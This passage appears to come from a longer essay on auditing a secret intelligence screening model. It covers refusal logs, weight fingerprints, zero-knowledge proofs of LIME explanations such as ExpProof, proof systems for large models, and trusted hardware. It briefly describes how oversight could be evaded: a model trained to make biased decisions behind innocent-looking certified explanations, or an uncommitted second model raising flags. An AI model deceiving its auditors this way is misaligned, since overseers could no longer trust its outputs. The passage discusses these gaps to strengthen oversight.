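The log of refusals is most useful for checking whether the service withheld an explanation or had none. Suppose the service cited classification each time it declined to explain a flag last year, 40 times in all. A cleared inspector can ask to see the 40 full explanations. If the service produces 28 that stand up to testing, secrecy was a plausible reason in those cases. In the other 12, it had no good explanation to withhold, and the recipients deserved to know that. A judge, partner or policy official with a lower clearance could not make this check.

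A complete file would also help a foreign spy, since it would list the model's sources, weaknesses and blind spots in one place. The service could keep the file on its own premises and let inspectors run their tests there, as long as they could take their conclusions away. An unclassified public summary might give the model's general purpose and the number of wrong flags and refusals.

### Tying a flag to a fixed model

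An overseer who tests a model in June needs to know that it is the same model that flagged the factory in March. When the service puts the model into use, it can compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and give it to the overseer. In June the overseer computes the fingerprint of the model on the test machine and compares it with the one the service provided. If anyone has changed even one weight, the two will not match.

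The fingerprint is a form of commitment, which binds someone to a hidden value without revealing it. A cleared inspector can later open the model and check it against the fingerprint. A judge or a foreign partner may not be allowed to do this, so the service would need to give them a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

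*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applied this to explanations. Its example is a bank that refuses a loan and has reasons to give a harmless explanation. The bank could make its decisions with one model and its explanations with another, or adjust the explanation method until the explanation looked innocent.

Their system uses LIME, a method that tries many small variations on the input, records the model's answers, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. The weights of that sum are the explanation. With the system in place, an exchange runs as follows:

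1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model and fixes the settings of the explanation method.
2. The customer submits an application together with a random number.
3. The bank combines that number with a secret one it committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate the variations. Neither side can pick variations that suit it.
4. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a proof that it calculated the explanation as agreed, using the committed model.
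5. The customer's computer checks the proof without seeing the model.

A standard LIME explanation of a neural network took at most about a minute and a half to prove and 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that starts from the nearest input with the opposite answer took almost five minutes to prove. However, the networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, at most 23 inputs and fewer than 1,000 weights.

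### Proofs for larger models

Newer systems handle models millions of times that size, but they prove a model's output, not an explanation of it. One of them, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a language model with seven billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds, but the method reveals some of the weights to the person checking, so it is unsuitable for a secret model.

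In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of a 32-billion-weight model on a text of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The proof took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. If each variation took as long, a LIME explanation with 300 variations would need nearly eight hours and about $19. An agency could afford that for a flag that leads to sanctions, but hardly for thousands of flags a day. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full zero-knowledge auditing for on-demand audits.

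Sable isn't zero-knowledge, however. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a hidden model's weights, and explaining 66 flags would take nearly that many if each explanation needed 300 separately proved runs. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It has proved outputs of a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. It works on texts of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers only the next token. One token could be enough for a model that answers only "flag" or "no flag", but a file of intercepted emails would often be longer than 1,024 tokens.

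Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number calculations, which slightly changes its answers. Sable's version produced the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. If a service used the original model to raise flags and the provable version to explain them, a site scoring 0.81 on one might score 0.79 on the other. The service would therefore have to use the provable version for both.

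An option that needs less computation is to run the model in a protected area of a chip, which signs a statement identifying the program that ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how auditors can use such hardware to confirm that a particular model took a particular test and that nobody altered the results. The reader has to trust the chip and its maker, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. The hardware may be good enough for an overseer who already trusts the service's computers to some extent.

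### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't show that the model is accurate or that its input was true. The screening model is wrong about 69 per cent of the sites it flags, yet every flag could come with a valid proof. If Curveball's reports had gone into a model, a proof could have confirmed each step of a calculation based on his fabrications.

It also can't establish that the service obtained its data lawfully. Researchers are also developing proofs about a model's training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested them on models with up to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took about two minutes per billion, and answering a challenge about a 512-token text took up to 131 seconds. Such a proof could tie a model to a fixed set of training records, but someone would still have to examine the warrants and contracts behind those records.

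ExpProof guarantees that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that the explanation is faithful to the model. LIME replaces the model with a simple sum, which may be a poor match. For example, the sum gives the emails one fixed weight, so it can't show that they add twice as much to the factory's score when the model also has the other two inputs. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a developer could train a model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations, which the proof would then certify.

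The service could also run a second model that it never committed to. A commitment covers only the flags that come with a proof, so an overseer has to require every flag to record the fingerprint of the model that produced it, and then look for flags without one.

The proof also doesn't solve the original problem of explaining an output to uncleared readers without exposing sources. It hides the model's weights but leaves the explanation readable, and "emails, 0.44" reveals that emails were intercepted whether or not a proof accompanies it.
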